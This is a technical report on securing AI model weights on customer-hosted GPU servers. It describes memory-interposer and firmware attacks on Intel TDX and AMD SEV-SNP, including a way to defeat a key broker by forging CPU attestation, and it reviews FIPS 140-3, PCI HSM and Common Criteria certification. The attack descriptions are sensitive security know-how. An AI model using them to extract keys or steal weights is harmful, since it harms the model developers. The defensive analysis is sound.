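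The AMD result was narrower. AMD's newest processors hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the interposer reads the encrypted data from the connection outside the chip. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. These keys belonged to the software in the virtual machine and did not let the researchers forge AMD's attestation reports, whereas the stolen Intel key had let them forge Intel's. One likely reason for the difference is that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe their use.

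TEE.fail's list of results does not include copying a model's weights out of a GPU. The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research when it became public.

### DDRop and the software attacks of 2026

TEE.fail required bulky equipment and a slowdown of the server's memory, which a careful operator might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed both drawbacks with a small board that runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. The board makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it, so the processor keeps using old data.

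According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack requires a board costing under $200, brief physical access to the server and software control of it. On Intel TDX, the researchers switched a confidential virtual machine into debug mode, took full control of it and forged attestation reports, without needing a bug in the virtual machine's own software. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, though SEV-SNP also lacks a freshness check.

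Researchers also broke SEV-SNP in 2026 without opening the case. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an attack in which a privileged host runs its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. Such attacks matter here because the owner of a server controls its firmware and hypervisor. AMD had released processor updates against StackWarp in July and October 2025.

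Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, uses malicious motherboard firmware. AMD's security processor keeps a table of which virtual machine may use each part of memory. The firmware prevents the table from being set up, yet the server reports that SEV-SNP is working. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attacker can then read protected memory and forge attestation reports, the attack has a 100% success rate, and AMD has issued firmware updates. *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack that diverts the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, with similar results.

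*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software attack, which extracted the secret seed that an AMD EPYC Milan processor uses to derive its attestation signing keys. Milan is an older generation of server chip. As the title suggests, a thief with the seed could make a machine appear up to date when it isn't, so a broker that requires the latest firmware would be relying on the thief's own claim that it is installed.

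Most attacks on GPUs have also used software. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which uses a technique called Rowhammer, in which code on the GPU accesses certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value. The attacker then takes over the host computer. The customer in the running example already controls the host, so GPUBreach gives them little new.

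A physical attack on the GPU's own memory would be more serious, because Hopper keeps the weights there unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says NVIDIA's newer B100 encrypts this memory, but the paper's tests did not include one because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode.

### The falling cost of equipment

Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of equipment for intercepting server memory at around $170,000, a figure they trace to the Membuster attack. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) carried out that attack on an earlier form of SGX in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Membuster inferred secrets from the pattern of memory addresses a program used, without reading the encrypted data.

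Chuang and colleagues built their own equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple tools, and they call the earlier figure of $170,000 a vast overestimate. That figure had supported some operators of TEE-based services, who treated the expense as a defence and argued that physical attacks required a well-equipped laboratory.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the attacks collected different information from different generations of memory. The lower one also covers only equipment, not the time and skill of the specialists who had to work out how an undocumented system behaves. Later attackers can reuse much of that work. The DDRop team has released its board design and code, so the next attacker will probably need less skill and less money. Evaluators have formal ways to score these factors, but even without a score, $1,000 is trivial compared with the value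 of a frontier model.

### From a stolen CPU key to the GPU

None of the four interposer attacks extracted a GPU's signing key. A stolen CPU key still defeats the GPU's attestation, because the GPU's report does not prove which computer the GPU is attached to. The broker relies on the software in the confidential virtual machine for that information, and it trusts that software based on the CPU's report.

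A customer who can forge the CPU report needs only a real NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, which may be in another machine. The customer passes the broker's fresh random number to that GPU, then presents the GPU's genuine report alongside the forged CPU report. Both reports have valid signatures, so the broker releases the model key.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the central part of this on dstack, a software kit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications, one a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

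Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs don't prevent this theft, because the customer doesn't need to intercept them. The attack also has to succeed only once. The customer can then remove the interposer, and an inspector who later opens the case might find nothing wrong.

### What the chip makers exclude

Intel has left these attacks unfixed because it never promised to stop them. It says, as it did in a 2021 paper, that AES-XTS provides limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore does not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability. It says those who depend on attestation "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

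Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms covered by the DDR5 research and leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD takes the same view, saying in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Both companies also told the DDRop researchers that the attack fell outside their threat models.

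NVIDIA's white paper covers interposers but excludes sophisticated physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* gives examples of these, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. This boundary is reasonable for the GPU alone, since opening a package is much harder than fitting an interposer board to a memory slot. But NVIDIA's design relies on a CPU TEE whose maker excludes interposers, so the developer gets only the CPU maker's weaker guarantee.

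The researchers object to how people sell and use these products. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, yet many applications adopt TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

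Schneier's remark overstates what Intel and AMD promised, because both had published the exclusion before these attacks, but it more fairly describes what a buyer is likely to believe. The exclusion appears in technical papers, while some descriptions call the technology tamper-proof. A buyer that checks its equipment against CVE lists will not find TEE.fail under Intel's name, and a vulnerable server can still show as fully up to date. Vendors could state the limit in the product summary and the attestation documentation, where the people writing a broker's release policy would see it.

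### Guarded sites and proof of location

An attacker needs physical access to a server to install an interposer, so the obvious defence is to keep the server in a guarded building. This works well in a large cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a cloud provider would not attack machines in its own data centre, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. The provider acts as a neutral party between the owner of the data and the company that runs the service.

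Locks and cameras help against a dishonest technician if the customer's management is honest. In the running example, however, the customer is the suspected thief and also guards the room. Someone else would have to control access to the server continuously, because DDRop takes minutes to install.

A developer that does trust a particular site still has to know that the server is there. Ordinary attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is. Several schemes try to supply the missing fact:

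- Rezabek and colleagues use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that signs a record of how the machine started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the verifier compares its record with the CPU's report to confirm that both come from one machine. Their prototype ran on Intel TDX in Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements that the scheme needs.
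- AMD can issue a cloud provider with a special signing key, so that a report shows which provider the machine belongs to. AMD's documents give other organisations no clear way to obtain one.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a statement about the machines it controls, but only for SGX and TDX.
- Sakurai's TEE Anchor works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The organisation signs a certificate for each chip's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence.
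- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register that links chips to physical locations. Members may witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each entry.

The checks are fast enough to be practical. Sakurai measured about 5.2 milliseconds of extra checking on TDX and cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for obtaining a TPM's signed record. TEE Anchor also stops an attacker who uses a key stolen from another machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from.

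These schemes are much weaker when the registered site belongs to the attacker. Sakurai explicitly excludes both attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines and hardware compromised before delivery. If the customer in the running example signs the certificate, it only confirms that the server belongs to the customer, which the developer already knew. An outside witness would provide better evidence, but a visit shows only where the server was that day. Without tamper-evident tags or repeated inspections, the customer could open the server undetected after the witness leaves.

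Location checks can also help protect attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can redirect such a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Sakurai argues that the stronger designs fail only if a private key leaks, and that proof of location would help because stealing the key normally takes physical access, which the customer in the running example has.

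### Revoking stolen keys

A chip maker can revoke a stolen key only after someone reports the theft. Sakurai notes that the chip maker may then take time to act, so TEE Anchor lets the organisation that endorsed a machine withdraw its own certificate sooner. But a customer that stole the key from its own server has a strong incentive not to report the theft.

Revocation also cannot protect weights that have already been stolen. It can stop the thief from obtaining the next model, which is useful to a developer that releases a new one every few months. Firmware updates can help too, because they change the attestation keys and a broker can refuse reports signed with the old ones. But the weakness is in the hardware, so a customer that extracted one key can attack the same server again after the update.

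### Changing the encryption

A lasting fix requires changes to the processor hardware. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips, and the researchers expect interposer attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Software can disguise repeated values, but the researchers warn that this is likely to be expensive, and every program that handles a secret would have to do it correctly.

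Intel recommends one existing feature, an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that adds a check value to stored data. Intel says this gives additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. The mode does not hide repeated values from an observer, and it would probably not stop DDRop, since old data stored with its old check value should still pass. A full repair needs encryption that changes with every write and a way to detect stale data, both fast enough for terabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

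NVIDIA's reference design exposes the model key to a $1,000 attack. Developers could reduce their dependence on the CPU by adopting Pattern Labs and Anthropic's alternative design, in which only the accelerator can obtain the model key. To get the weights, a thief with a stolen Intel key would then also need a GPU's signing key or a way into the GPU itself.

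## FIPS 140-3 validation of the cryptographic parts

The interposer attacks targeted keys rather than weights. In the United States and Canada, the main security standard for equipment that stores and uses keys is FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standard) 140-3. It takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme that checks products against FIPS 140-3, a process called validation. Federal agencies in both countries accept validated products for protecting sensitive information.

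Each certificate covers one cryptographic module, meaning the hardware, firmware or software inside a boundary that the vendor declares. A server maker can advertise validated parts even if the model weights never enter any of them. For the developer in the running example, where the boundary lies matters more than the security level on the certificate.

### From a declared boundary to a certificate

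The vendor first draws the boundary, lists the components inside it and chooses a target level for each section of the standard. A separate test feeds known inputs to the vendor's cryptographic algorithms and compares the outputs with the correct answers. This test finds programming errors, but it would not flag the deterministic memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited, because that encryption worked as designed.

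The vendor also hires an accredited laboratory, which examines the design, exercises the module's functions and, for hardware, tests the casing. NIST (2026) publishes a list of modules at this stage but describes it as a marketing service for vendors. An entry means the vendor has a contract and the laboratory has the module and its documents, but NIST does not yet have detailed information about the module. On 28 November 2026 the list had 226 entries, some dating from March 2024.

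The laboratory then submits its report, and the module moves to a second list, for modules in process. Reviewers at the two agencies read the report and send the laboratory questions, but they do not repeat the tests. Modules spend much of this stage waiting. In *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*, the sec-certs project, which tracks security certificates, recorded at least 377 days for one Amazon component. The component spent 329 of those days in a queue, 25 under review and 23 in the exchange of comments.

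If the review succeeds, NIST publishes a certificate record and the module's security policy, which describes what the module does and how to operate it. Mobile-ID's *NIST CMVP Validation Record* restates the record for the vendor's own key-storage token. It includes the usual fields, such as the status, overall level, laboratory, exact firmware version and "sunset" date. The token was validated in June 2026, and its sunset date is in January 2031, less than five years later.

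A FIPS 140-3 certificate names an exact firmware version, which can conflict with the requirements of a server that relies on attestation. When a chip maker fixes a vulnerability, a carefully configured key broker starts to require the new firmware, but the certificate still names the old version. Until the chip maker updates the validation, a developer that requires firmware to be both the latest and validated may have no version that qualifies.

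The security policy that AMD (2025) published for a module in its "Genoa" server processors is AMD's own description of a product that the laboratory, atsec information security, has tested. The laboratory explains in the policy that it arranged AMD's text without altering the technical statements and that AMD did the final editing. The laboratory's own report is part of the submission but is not public. According to the monthly certificates from NIST (2026), the programme's mark does not imply that either government endorses a product.

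### The end of FIPS 140-2

Many products still carry certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. Under NIST's transition schedule, these stayed active until 21 September 2026 and then moved to a historical list. Under that schedule, agencies may keep historical modules in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not choose them for new ones. By late November, every module NIST listed as under test was being tested against FIPS 140-3.

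Because of the change of status, a developer choosing a key-storage device now should look for a FIPS 140-3 certificate and check the date on any brochure that advertises "FIPS 140-2 Level 3", although the change did not make any device easier to open.

### Physical security at the four levels

Physical security is one of the standard's twelve sections. Its demands rise steeply from one level to the next.

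| Level | Main physical demands | What happens when someone opens the module |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS Level 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | Possibly nothing that anyone would notice |
| FIPS Level 2 | An opaque covering, and a coating, seals or locks that show tampering | Visible damage remains for an inspector to find |
| FIPS Level 3 | A hard coating, hard resin or a strong case; vents that block probes; erasure of unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door | The attempt is likely to wreck the module or erase its keys |
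| FIPS Level 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction; protection against abnormal temperature and voltage and against deliberately induced faults | The module erases its keys at once |

FIPS Level 2 requires tamper evidence, meaning signs that someone has opened the case. This works when an honest owner inspects the equipment and reports what it finds, but in the running example the customer would be both the one tampering and the one inspecting. Tamper response, which erases the secrets when someone opens the case, does not depend on the customer's honesty. Only FIPS Level 4 requires it for every way into a module made of several chips. At FIPS Level 3, a module with no cover to open can pass by being encased in hard resin instead.

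The standard covers heat, cold and unusual voltages because an attacker can use them to make a chip misbehave, for instance by skipping a check. At FIPS Level 3, the vendor can either build in sensors that react to these conditions or have the laboratory show that the module stays secure under them, while FIPS Level 4 requires the sensors.

The overall level on a certificate is the lowest level the module reached in any applicable section, so a module may have better physical protection than its overall level suggests. For example, Apple's key-storage modules on NIST's list of products under test have the label "SL2/PHY3", which means FIPS Level 2 overall and Level 3 in physical security. A buyer who wants to know how hard a module is to open has to check the physical-security level in its security policy.

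### Why non-invasive security is "not applicable"

A non-invasive attack extracts a key through a side channel, such as the chip's power use or radio emissions, without touching anything inside the boundary. FIPS 140-3 has a section on these attacks, but security policies routinely mark it "not applicable", even for high-end products.

FIPS 140-3 leaves the tests for its non-invasive security section to a NIST supplement, SP 800-140F. NIST has not approved any test metrics there, so laboratories have nothing to measure a product against. Vendors can describe their countermeasures in the section on mitigation of other attacks instead. AMD marks both sections as not applicable for its Level 1 module, and Entrust and Google do the same for two Level 3 key-storage devices. These products may still have countermeasures, but their certificates are not evidence of them.

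Even if the section had tests, it would not cover a memory interposer, because the wires an interposer touches usually lie outside the cryptographic boundary. The physical-security section does not apply to those wires either.

### AMD's module checks one signature and stops

The module in AMD's certificate for Genoa, for example, has a narrow boundary. It consists of a small piece of firmware and two circuits in the processor's security coprocessor, one for RSA signatures and one for SHA2-384 hashes. Even the processor core that runs the firmware's ordinary instructions is outside the boundary.

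The validated module's only security service verifies a digital signature while the server starts. The boot program passes it a database of keys, a signature and a 4,096-bit RSA public key. The module checks that the signature matches, reports success or failure, then removes itself from memory and does not run again until the next boot. All of this happens before the host starts a confidential virtual machine and long before the weights arrive.

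The module's only key is the public key that the boot program supplies, and a thief would gain nothing by reading it. The policy therefore specifies little physical protection, only production-grade parts and a standard sealing coat. FIPS Level 1 is a reasonable choice for such a module because the check must be correct but involves no secret.

A buyer would be wrong to read the certificate as covering the processor. The module's approved algorithms include RSA and SHA2-384 but not AES, so the module cannot contain the AES engine that encrypts the server's memory. Its list of keys also omits the one that signs SEV-SNP attestation reports. The certificate therefore covers none of the protections that the running example needs from an AMD processor. The weaknesses that the interposer attacks and Fabricked exploited are also outside its scope.

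The certificate is narrow in other ways too. The laboratory tested seven EPYC models, and NIST makes no statement about whether the module works correctly on others. The server's manufacturer also has to switch the module on in production by setting one bit in the security processor's configuration. An administrator can check this with a Linux command that prints "FipsStatus: PASS", but the administrator works for the customer, so the developer has to trust the customer to report the result accurately.

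### NVIDIA's certificate for the H100

The H100 is a much more interesting case because its memory holds the weights while the model runs. Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the validation, announced the result in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. The announcement lists an overall level of FIPS Level 2 and certificate number 5446, and refers readers to NIST's site for the security policy.

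The announcement leaves out the boundary and the physical security level, the two facts a model owner most needs. Since the overall level is the lowest of the section levels, physical security should be at FIPS Level 2 or higher, which requires at least an opaque covering that shows tampering.

The boundary is harder to guess. The module is named after the whole GPU, which suggests a wide boundary, but names are a poor guide. NVIDIA could have drawn the boundary around the chip package, which includes the high-bandwidth memory where Hopper keeps plaintext weights, or around a small security block that holds only keys. The developer should check the module's security policy for the boundary before relying on the certificate in its own release policy.

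Even the wide boundary would protect the weights less than it seems to. The FIPS 140-3 rules for erasure, entry and export apply to "sensitive security parameters", such as keys and passwords. Model weights are ordinary data under the standard, so a GPU could meet every rule about keys without erasing the weights when someone opens it. At FIPS Level 2, there may be no automatic erasure at all.

The certificate can support a claim that the GPU performs its cryptography correctly. That matters for the encrypted link between the CPU and the GPU, but it does not help on the unencrypted NVLink connections of an eight-GPU H100 board. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode also brings four separate switch chips into the confidential virtual machine, and a boundary around one GPU would exclude them.

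### How long NVIDIA's validations take

The H100 probably received certificate 5446 in July 2026, about 29 months after it entered the list of modules under test. It was already under test on 22 February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. The certificate date is an estimate based on NIST's numbering, which is roughly sequential. Mobile-ID's certificate 5331 dates from 16 June 2026, and ExecutiveBiz reported number 5450, for a Thales key-storage module, in late July.

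By then, NVIDIA had released Blackwell. A Blackwell GPU needs its own validation, and so do later firmware versions for the H100. A developer that accepted only validated GPUs would have to run its models on the older generation, which has unencrypted NVLink. A newer GPU without a certificate may well be safer for this server.

At least one more NVIDIA module is awaiting validation. sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module* (2026) tracks a module in Vera, the CPU in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems. The module appeared on the list of modules in process on 21 August 2026, went into review on 16 September and was still in review on 6 November. "PSC" probably stands for a security controller inside the processor, which would again make the module's boundary much smaller than the chip. NIST's list of products under test displayed 225 modules on 28 November, none of them from NVIDIA, though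 NIST withheld one other entry.

The same list includes other parts of a GPU server. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has submitted its server management controllers and the secure enclaves inside them. Fortanix, whose key service works with NVIDIA's validated Dell server, entered its DSM Appliance on 27 November. Intel's three processor entries are for modules in Arrow Lake, Lunar Lake, and Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake. These are personal computer chips, so the entries don't apply to a Xeon server that runs TDX.

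### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is built to hold cryptographic keys and use them without revealing them. Banks use HSMs to check card PINs, and certificate authorities use them to sign the certificates that identify websites. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) describes an HSM at FIPS Level 3 overall and in physical security.

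The nShield 5s is a card that plugs into a server's PCIe slot, as many GPUs do. Its boundary is the outer surface of the metal heat sink and hard potting resin that enclose the electronics. Anyone who wants to probe a wire inside has to get through the metal or resin first. The memory slots of a GPU server lack this protection.

The card's firmware blocks the import or export of secret and private keys in plaintext. An administrator must erase the card's unprotected keys before leaving the approved FIPS Level 3 mode. Entrust also builds the same card into larger network appliances, where the cryptographic boundary is still the card's resin, not the surrounding appliance.

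FIPS Level 3 protection can also fit in a single chip. Google (2026) describes an HSM whose boundary is the surface, edges and pins of one chip, which communicates only over USB. Users prove their identity with a digital signature. Google calculates that an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second, the maximum rate, for a minute would succeed with a probability of 60,000/2<sup>128</sup>, or about 2 in 10<sup>34</sup>. The policy cites a limit of 1 in 100,000.

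| Module | Overall level | Boundary | What is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD "Genoa" coprocessor module | FIPS Level 1 | One piece of firmware and two circuits in the processor | A public key; neither the weights nor the memory that carries them |
| NVIDIA H100 | FIPS Level 2, according to Corsec | Absent from the announcement | The weights only if the boundary includes the GPU's memory |
| Entrust nShield 5s | FIPS Level 3 | The card, out to its heat sink and resin | Keys |
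| Google HSM | FIPS Level 3 | The whole chip | Keys |

Neither HSM could run a large model, so the weights would never be inside one. An HSM is useful at the key broker, where it can encrypt the model key for the server inside the HSM, so the key never appears in the broker's ordinary memory. Then, if the key service has to be on the customer's premises, the customer could steal the whole machine and still not read the key.

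The customer could still try to misuse the key through the HSM, which carries out requests from any program with the right credentials. If the software that checks attestations runs on an ordinary server next to the HSM, an administrator could alter it and have the HSM encrypt the model key for the administrator's computer. To prevent this, the check has to run inside protected hardware, or the developer has to keep the credentials. A forged attestation would defeat either measure.

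### Tamper response and the payment industry's standard

In a typical tamper-responding device, a mesh of fine conductive tracks surrounds the circuit board, and resin fills the space around it. A drill or blade breaks a track or connects two of them, and a monitoring circuit detects the change in resistance. A battery powers the circuit when the device is unplugged. The device needs to erase only one short master key, which encrypts all the others, so it can finish before the attacker gets through.

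The payment card industry has long depended on such devices, since a stolen PIN key can expose many customers at once. Its standards body, the PCI Security Standards Council, publishes its own requirements for HSMs under the name PCI PTS HSM. They overlap with FIPS 140-3 but ask for several things that matter to the owner of a model:

- Tamper detection and response are basic requirements, so a device cannot rely on hard resin alone.
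- Laboratories consider whether an attacker could learn a key from the device's power use or emissions, which FIPS 140-3 certificates usually leave out.
- They rate attacks by attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs.
- Some requirements cover manufacturing and the journey from the factory to the first installation, when someone could tamper with a device before it holds any keys.

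PCI approvals also state where a device may be deployed. A restricted approval is valid only in a controlled environment, such as a guarded room with supervised access, while an unrestricted one has no such condition. FIPS certificates do not make this distinction. It matters in the running example because the customer guards the room, so the protection that a restricted approval assumes is missing.

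PCI PTS HSM evaluates devices that protect payment keys and PINs. An approved HSM could hold a model's decryption key, but, as with FIPS 140-3, the approval would not cover the server that uses the key.

### Sealing a whole GPU server

Since the weaknesses are in the server, one option is to put the entire server inside a tamper-responding case, but the first difficulty is heat. NVIDIA lists the PCIe version of the H100 at 350 watts. The card has no fan and relies on the server's fans to push air through it. Eight such cards give off 2,800 watts of heat, not including the processors and memory.

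Resin and mesh trap heat, and openings for air would also let an attacker insert probes. Entrust avoids this problem by making the heat sink part of the boundary, so heat leaves through solid metal. That is practical for one small card but much less so for a server full of GPUs. Liquid cooling could help, because a few pipes can carry heat out of an otherwise closed case, but the pipes would have to cross the mesh without leaving a gap. The heat problem looks expensive to solve, but probably solvable.

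Size makes the sensors less reliable. A mesh around a server is far larger than one around a card, and it must leave room for power, network and cooling connections. Vibration, temperature changes or a rough delivery could set it off. When an HSM erases its keys by mistake, the owner can usually restore them from an encrypted backup. A false alarm in the GPU server would stop the model until the broker released a new key, which could take days at an isolated site. The manufacturer would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, but that would also help an attacker.

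The server also has more to erase, including the plaintext weights in a running Hopper GPU's memory. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and for longer when they are cold, so the case would have to overwrite the weights or cut the power well before an intruder could reach the chips. Cutting the power does not erase the signing key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU. Tamper response would affect the broker only if the case held its own secret and destroyed it when opened, and the broker required proof of that secret before each release.

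Servicing may be the hardest problem. Fans, power supplies, memory modules and GPUs all fail, and technicians open the case to replace them. An HSM's owner can send back the whole card and install another, but an eight-GPU server costs many times as much. Someone other than the customer would have to open, repair and reseal the server, or the customer would have to pay for a spare. Some repairs can be done with the case shut, as when NVIDIA disables faulty memory channels in a Hopper GPU, but someone still has to open the case to replace a failed memory module.

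Without developing a module specifically for model weights, a manufacturer could still protect just the CPU and its main memory. Soldering the memory to the board and covering both with a tamper-responding lid would leave no slot for an interposer. It would also involve much less heat and surface area than sealing eight GPUs. However, one faulty memory chip would mean replacing the whole board, and the customer could not add memory later. The GPUs would remain outside the lid, but it would be much harder to steal the CPU's attestation key, which is the easier route to the weights.

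## Common Criteria and the rating of attack difficulty

A tamper-responding lid over the CPU and its memory helps only if it is hard to get through. FIPS 140-3 requires certain features, such as a hard coating or a sensor, but has no scale for the effort an attacker would need. Laboratories working under Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating IT products, score each attack by the time, skill and equipment it takes.

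Common Criteria covers almost any product, from smartcards to operating systems, so it has no single list of requirements that every product must meet. The vendor largely chooses which threats its product should withstand. Two products with the same grade can therefore protect against quite different threats, and a buyer has to read the certification documents to find out which.

### What the vendor submits and what the laboratory does

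The vendor first defines the target of evaluation, the exact product or part of a product that the laboratory will examine. It then writes a security target, a document that lists what the product protects, which threats it counters and how. The security target also states assumptions about the product's surroundings, for instance that guards control who enters the building. Evaluators accept these assumptions and do not try attacks that the assumptions rule out.

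A protection profile is a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. A vendor that claims to meet a profile cannot omit a threat the profile includes. DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025), for example, covers components that store keys and other secrets inside a larger device. Google, Samsung, two test laboratories, and the American and British certification schemes contributed to it.

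The vendor also picks an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, evaluators examine more evidence in more detail. At EAL4, for example, they study the product's design and source code, check how the developer secures its sites, and test the product. The level measures how thorough the evaluation is, so a product at EAL6 may counter fewer threats than one at EAL2.

The vulnerability analysis, known as AVA_VAN, is the part of the evaluation most relevant to theft, and it has five grades. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and try to exploit them. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, they also look for new ones. At each grade above that, the analysis is more thorough and the assumed attacker is stronger. Each EAL includes a minimum AVA_VAN grade, but the vendor can ask for a higher one.

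A certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. The public can read the security target and a short certification report, while the laboratory's full technical report stays confidential.

### NVIDIA's certificate for DRIVE OS

In February 2026, NVIDIA obtained an EAL4 certificate for the hypervisor in DRIVE OS, its operating system for vehicles. The hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart on NVIDIA's Orin chip. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, the evaluation included AVA_VAN.3 and the certificate is valid until 19 February 2031.

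NVIDIA (2025) defines the target of evaluation in its security target as four software files: the hypervisor's kernel, a helper program for each virtual machine, a configuration table and a system manager. The evaluation target excludes the Orin chip, the firmware that starts it and the software in its secure area. NVIDIA claims no protection profile, so it chose the threats itself. It considers outside attackers who exploit a software flaw or insert malicious code into an application.

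NVIDIA also assumes that the hardware is "physically secure and resistant to tampering" and is protected from unauthorised physical access and direct attacks. The security target does not specify who provides this protection. Its similarly named objective for the operational environment requires only that the Orin hardware work correctly, without side effects that harm security.

Evaluators at SGS Brightsight, a laboratory in the Netherlands, repeated NVIDIA's complete test plan and added a few tests of their own, according to *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026). They spent three weeks on penetration testing, one week each on badly handled input, hidden functions and poor checks of whether data is authentic. They tried only logical attacks, not physical ones, and found no exploitable vulnerability.

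Suppose a developer runs its model in one of these virtual machines in a car. The certificate is good evidence that an attacker who takes over the entertainment system, in another virtual machine, cannot read the weights. It is not evidence that the weights are safe from the car's owner, who can remove the computer and probe its memory. NVIDIA's assumption is reasonable for a hypervisor, since software cannot stop someone from attaching a probe to a wire, but it means a buyer would be wrong to treat EAL4 as a rating of the whole computer.

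Even at EAL7, the highest assurance level, evaluators working from the same security target would demand a far more rigorous proof that the hypervisor separates its virtual machines, but they would still have no reason to open the case.

The certification report states that the evaluation revealed no threats that the product's own functions fail to counter. The text that follows looks like a leftover template instruction to keep that sentence only if no assumptions about the environment counter threats. NVIDIA's security target has four assumptions, including the one about physical protection, so the sentence probably should have been deleted.

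Other countries do not always recognize a Common Criteria certificate at its full assurance level. According to Brown, the international agreement on Common Criteria generally covers evaluations only up to EAL2 plus flaw remediation, the vendor's process for fixing reported faults. A European agreement extends recognition to EAL4 for all products and to higher levels for certain types.

### How European laboratories score an attack

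When evaluators find a way to break a product, they have to decide whether an attacker of the relevant strength could carry out the attack. European laboratories have one scoring method for smartcards and another for "hardware devices with security boxes". These devices depend on a physical envelope for much of their security, according to the EU's description, quoted on the legislation site Lexaris. HSMs and payment terminals are typical examples.

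A GPU server is closer to these devices than to a smartcard, because the interposer attack targets the wires between components rather than the inside of a chip. But an ordinary server case is not a security box, so applying the method to one extends it beyond its intended use. Applus+ (2025), a test laboratory, provides some precedent for this. It draws parallels between security boxes and the electronic control units in cars, and calls the scoring model mature and effective.

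*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the points used to rate how difficult an attack is. Evaluators score every attack twice. The identification score covers the work of inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds. The exploitation score covers the work a different attacker would need to do to repeat it on another unit by following written instructions. The attack potential is the sum of the two scores.

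| Factor | Points for finding the attack / repeating it |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; up to a day 1/2; up to a week 2/3; up to a month 3/4; longer 5/7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 1/1; expert 2/3; experts in several fields 5/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 3/4 |
| Access to samples | Non-functional 1/1; functional 2/2; fully operational 4/4 |
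| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, with no risk of detection 0/0; under an hour of access needed 1/1; under a day 2/3; a week or more 4/5 |

ENISA defines several of these terms in ways that affect the result:

- Time means hours of labour, with 40 hours to a week and 180 to a month. If a computer works unattended, evaluators divide that time by three.
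- Restricted knowledge includes documents that the vendor hands out on request and keeps track of. Sensitive knowledge includes internal designs, which an attacker may have to get by deceiving staff or by exhaustive reverse engineering.
- A functional sample runs the final firmware but may contain only test keys, while a fully operational one would work in real use. An attack that needs more than one sample scores more, but not in proportion: two samples multiply the points by 1.5, and more than ten multiply them by 5.
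- Standard equipment is what anyone can buy easily, such as a soldering iron. Digital oscilloscopes and signal analysers are specialised. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, tightly controlled or made for the purpose.
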